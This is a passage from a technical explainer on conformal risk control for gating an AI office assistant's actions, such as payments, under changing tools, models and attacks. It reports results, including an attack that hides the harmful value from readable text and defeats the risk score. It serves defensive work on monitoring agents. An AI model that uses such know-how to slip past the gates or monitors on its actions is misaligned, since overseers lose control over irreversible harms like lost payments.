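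If the office assistant runs at τ = 0.2, its new log records what happens at that threshold but not how an episode would have continued at 0.4. A person can label a single rejected proposal, but the developer would need to run the assistant at 0.4 in a sandbox to learn how a whole episode would have gone.

### How far the risk can rise

There is a general bound on the damage from a change in conditions. If P is the old distribution of cases and Q the new one, then for a loss between 0 and 1,

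expected loss under Q ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose 5% of the assistant's proposals now use a tool that is absent from the log, and the rest are as before. The distance is 0.05, so the bound is 0.055, eleven times the budget of 0.005. The bound must be this high because every use of the new tool might lose a payment. In practice the developer seldom knows the distance, and estimating it for something as complex as an agent's tasks takes a lot of data. Rahman and colleagues, who state the bound for each argument role, say the bound is useful only when the distance is known or tightly bounded.

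They also tested the distance as an alarm by adding increasing amounts of noise to the risk scores. In one analysis, violations under a threshold set for each role without conformal calibration exceeded the 2% limit once the distance reached about 0.41. The theoretical bound at that distance is 43%, so it would have given no useful warning. The alarm also looks unreliable, since the correlation between distance and violations was only 0.10. However, another part of the same paper reports violations of 0.5% to 1.0% for that threshold at every noise level, which is below the limit.

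### Frozen and recalibrated thresholds

The same study measured what happens when attacks and models change. Rahman and colleagues set thresholds under one set of conditions and tested them in eight others, with a 2% limit on violated targets, such as email recipients. For each method, the table gives the average share of conditions in which it met the limit and its worst violation rate.

| Threshold | Met the limit, frozen | Worst rate, frozen | Met the limit, recalibrated | Worst rate, recalibrated |
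|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all roles, not conformal | 65.6% | 2.9% | – | – |
| One for all roles, conformal | 57.5% | 5.2% | – | – |
| One per role, not conformal | 100% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 2.9% |
| One per role, conformal | 100% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 0.8% |

With frozen thresholds, all of the improvement came from separating the roles and none from conformal calibration. Recalibrating the role thresholds made the results slightly worse. The frozen thresholds were probably stricter than necessary, while the recalibrated ones used more of the budget and sometimes exceeded it. The frozen thresholds did well without a guarantee, but restoring the guarantee requires recalibration on labelled cases from the new conditions.

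The frozen role thresholds also met the 2% limit on unfamiliar tools. Rahman and colleagues calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools and tested on the fourth, for each group and six models. The conformal role thresholds met the limit in all 24 cases, compared with 12 for a single conformal threshold, but they blocked or changed 42.2% of harmless arguments. New tools add another risk, because someone has to assign their arguments to roles and may label some wrongly. Target violations rose to 1.9% with 10% of the role labels wrong and to 4.5% with 30% wrong.

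In the hardest test, an attacker kept the harmful value out of the readable text. The risk score compares texts, so its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a violated argument above a harmless one, fell from 0.76 to 0.39. Random guessing would give 0.5. With a single threshold fixed before the change, the share of targets that were both violated and let through averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrated role thresholds kept that share at 0.04%, but only by intervening on 84% of harmless arguments.

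A jump in needless interventions after recalibration is a sign that the score needs repair. When the attacker's text was present but disguised, a score that compared short character sequences raised the ROC-AUC to 0.70 and cut needless interventions to 64%. These results come from recorded runs.

### Giving relevant cases more weight

If the developer knows how the mix of tasks has changed, the old log may still be usable. Weighted conformal risk control multiplies each old loss by the new frequency of that kind of case divided by its old frequency. If payments go from 5% of proposals to 10%, each payment in the log gets a weight of 2, and every other case gets 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The unseen case also gets the weight for its kind.

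If both lost payments at τ = 0.6 count double, the result rises from 0.00405 to at least 0.0059, which is over the budget. At τ = 0.4 it is at most 0.0045, so the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.4. As Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) note in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, this approach makes two strong assumptions. The developer must know the ratios or estimate them accurately, and a payment must be as likely to go wrong as before. The approach also can't help with a new tool, because the log has no cases to weight.

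Farinhas and colleagues' own method doesn't require the ratios. The developer chooses weights between 0 and 1 in advance, usually higher for recent cases, and takes the largest τ for which

(w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss is then at most α plus B times a weighted sum of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the full sequence of cases changes when the new case swaps places with one old case. If the cases are exchangeable, the distribution doesn't change and the extra term is zero. Otherwise the term is usually unknown, so the user has to hope the weights are small where the distances are large.

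One simulation set a target of 0.2 for the share of missed labels and let the data drift steadily. Standard conformal risk control averaged 0.225, while a weighted version, which reduced the weight of older data by 1% with each step into the past, averaged 0.182. When the data instead changed abruptly twice, the standard version averaged 0.246 and the weighted version 0.196.

The same weights would not work for the office assistant. They add up to less than 99 however long the log is, so the strictest possible budget is about 0.01, twice the assistant's budget of 0.005. If the weights instead shrank by 0.1% with each older case, the 999 cases would count as about 631, and the strictest possible budget would be about 0.0016. Meeting a small budget requires older cases to keep more of their weight, which makes it hard to adapt quickly.

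### Recalibrating as the log grows

A developer who recalibrates every week has many chances to end up with an error rate above the target. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that a standard conformal calibration with 500 cases and a 10% target has a 48% chance of this. A correction designed for one sample size, as in Learn then Test, makes it unlikely at that size. But if the developer keeps recalibrating as cases arrive, the error rate will eventually exceed the target, and will do so repeatedly.

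Their method limits the chance that this ever happens. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is within the budget at every size of the calibration set. The developer takes the largest threshold whose average loss is at most α − γₙ. For losses between 0 and 1 and a budget below one half, the margin is

γₙ = 1.44 · √(α(1 − α)hₙ / n)

hₙ = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π² / 6δ)

Here m is the smallest sample size at which the margin is no larger than the budget. With fewer than m samples, the method can't approve any threshold.

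For the office assistant, with α = 0.005 and δ = 0.1, m is 1,156, so the log of 999 cases is too short even if it contains no harm. Learn then Test needs 460 harmless cases. If harm continued at the logged rate, the developer would need about 4,200 cases to approve τ = 0.4, compared with about 1,400 for a single Learn then Test calibration. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no margin of this form can shrink at a faster rate and keep the guarantee.

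Despite its name, the "anytime-valid" method assumes independent cases from one unchanging distribution. It protects against repeated looks at a growing log, but not against changes such as new tools or attackers. A version for changed conditions needs the exact ratios between the new and old frequencies of cases. Hultberg and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data and the first also on photographs, but neither on agents.

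### Certifying a model that keeps changing

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses a model that changes while in use. Its main example is a hospital that fine-tunes a medical assistant every week and must ensure that at most 5% of the answers it releases fail an automatic check. For each candidate threshold, the method runs a series of bets, like those behind the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, on the answers that the threshold would release. It certifies a threshold once the bets have accumulated enough capital, and the system uses the most permissive certified threshold.

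With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released answers stays, at every moment, below the budget plus a drift allowance and a margin that shrinks as more answers go out. This requires three assumptions:

- The model and score for each answer are fixed before its result is known.
- A higher threshold never lowers the failure rate among released answers.
- The highest safe threshold doesn't fall between restarts of the method, or falls only within the declared drift allowance.

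The third assumption is the hardest to check, and a restart discards all certificates and costs about 100 to 400 rounds.

No stream went over budget in any of three tests: 480 streams replayed from eight question-answering benchmarks, 100 built from 10,300 answers by models that were being fine-tuned at the time, and 160 in which the researchers arranged the questions to try to make the method fail. But in nine of the 16 settings behind those last 160 streams, the method released no answers, so it could not have gone over budget.

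The error budgets in these tests ranged from 5% to 40%, but the office budget is 0.5%. Even if the theorem's unstated constants were 1, the margin after 10,000 released actions would be about 2.2 percentage points, more than four times the office budget.

The method also checks the answers it withholds, because otherwise it couldn't certify a higher threshold. A program can check withheld answers, but a person would have to judge withheld payments. If nobody judges them, the threshold is still valid but can't rise.

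### Adjusting the threshold after each loss

*Conformal Decision Theory*, by Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), does without a calibration set and adjusts the agent after every step. For a gate, the rule would be

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η(α − Lₜ)

The step size η sets how fast the threshold moves. A harmless step raises τ a little, and a loss above the budget lowers it. Adding up the adjustments shows that the average loss over t steps is exactly α + (τ₁ − τₜ₊₁)/(ηt). The average can be far above α only if the threshold has fallen a long way, and a low enough threshold prevents further harm. This gives

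average loss ≤ α + ((τ₁ − τ_safe)/η + K)/t

Here τ_safe is a setting at which the average loss falls to α or less within K steps. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an attacker, as long as such a setting exists. If reviewers catch the harm, a gate that asks every time meets this condition from the first step, so K is 1 and τ_safe is about 0.

With a budget of 0.005, a step size of 0.05 and a starting threshold τ of 0.6, one lost payment lowers τ by about 0.05, and 199 harmless proposals raise it back. The bound allows up to 13 lost payments beyond the budget, or 63 in 10,000 proposals instead of 50. A step size of 1 reduces that excess to 1.6, but after a lost payment at τ = 0.6, the assistant would ask about each of the next 80 or so proposals.

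Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area in recorded video, with a target average distance of 2 metres from the nearest person. They ran one scene once at each of four step sizes. At the smallest step size, the robot's average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the target, but it still collided with someone. At the other three, it avoided collisions but came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a person.

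As the collision illustrates, any rule that corrects itself after a loss can move the threshold only once the loss has happened. Lowering τ can prevent the next bad payment, but it doesn't recover the last one, and a later run of harmless proposals improves the average without undoing the loss. Khosravi and Huo make the same objection to long-run averages. The delay is worse if nobody notices a lost payment for weeks, because the threshold keeps rising in the meantime.

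The rule also lets the agent act more freely after a period without harm. With a step size of 0.05, 1,600 harmless proposals in a row would raise τ from 0.6 to 1.0, and the assistant would stop asking. A developer can prevent this by capping τ at the threshold calibrated in advance. The long-run bound still holds because the cap can only lower τ. It is safer to require approval for every action that could cause irreversible harm, and to use the adjustable threshold for mistakes that people can fix.

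### Moving to a new model

When a developer replaces the assistant's model, the existing log records the old model's behavior. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses that log to decide how far the new model may depart from the old one. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and the method needs an old policy that is known to be safe enough.

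Suppose that in some situation the old model pays a bill without asking 10% of the time and the new one does so 30% of the time. The ratio is 3, so each such payment in the old log counts three times when the developer estimates the new model's risk. If the developer estimates the risk of many candidate models this way and, among those that look safe, picks the one that acts most often without asking, the choice favours candidates whose risk the log happens to understate.

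The method instead caps the ratio and chooses the cap by conformal calibration. It starts near the old policy, loosens the cap step by step, and requires every setting along the way to meet the risk limit after a conservative correction. In use, the system draws possible actions and rejects some at random, so that the actions it carries out follow the capped policy. Raising the cap lets the assistant move from close to its old behaviour to acting almost like the new model, but it still can't take an action that the old model would never take.

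The expected loss is then within the user's limit from the new model's first day of use. The loss can be any bounded function, so it could include severity weights. The main assumption is that only the policy changes, while the tasks and the consequences of each action stay the same. New users or attackers would violate this assumption. The developer also needs the probability of each action under both the old and new models, which a commercial model may not provide.

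Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing which data to collect and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate risk limit sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. Neither task involved an agent that asks a person for help.

### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

1. Which harms does the loss include, and what is the worst outcome on the scale? Harm after a person's approval and harm from failing to act are often missing.
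2. Is the limit an average over proposals, executed actions or episodes?
3. Does the limit hold on average over possible calibration sets, or for this one with a stated failure probability?
4. How many independent episodes are in the calibration set, and how many severe harms did they contain?
5. Did the developer fix the budget and severity weights before looking at the calibration cases?
6. Have the model, prompts, tools, users or known attacks changed since calibration? If so, ask for a new calibration or for the assumption that makes the old one still apply.
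7. Did the calibration cover the whole system as it runs, including warnings, retries and any second model that can overrule the gate?
8. What are the current help rate and the harm rate in a random, labelled sample of executed actions?
9. Which irreversible actions can the agent take without asking, whatever their risk score?
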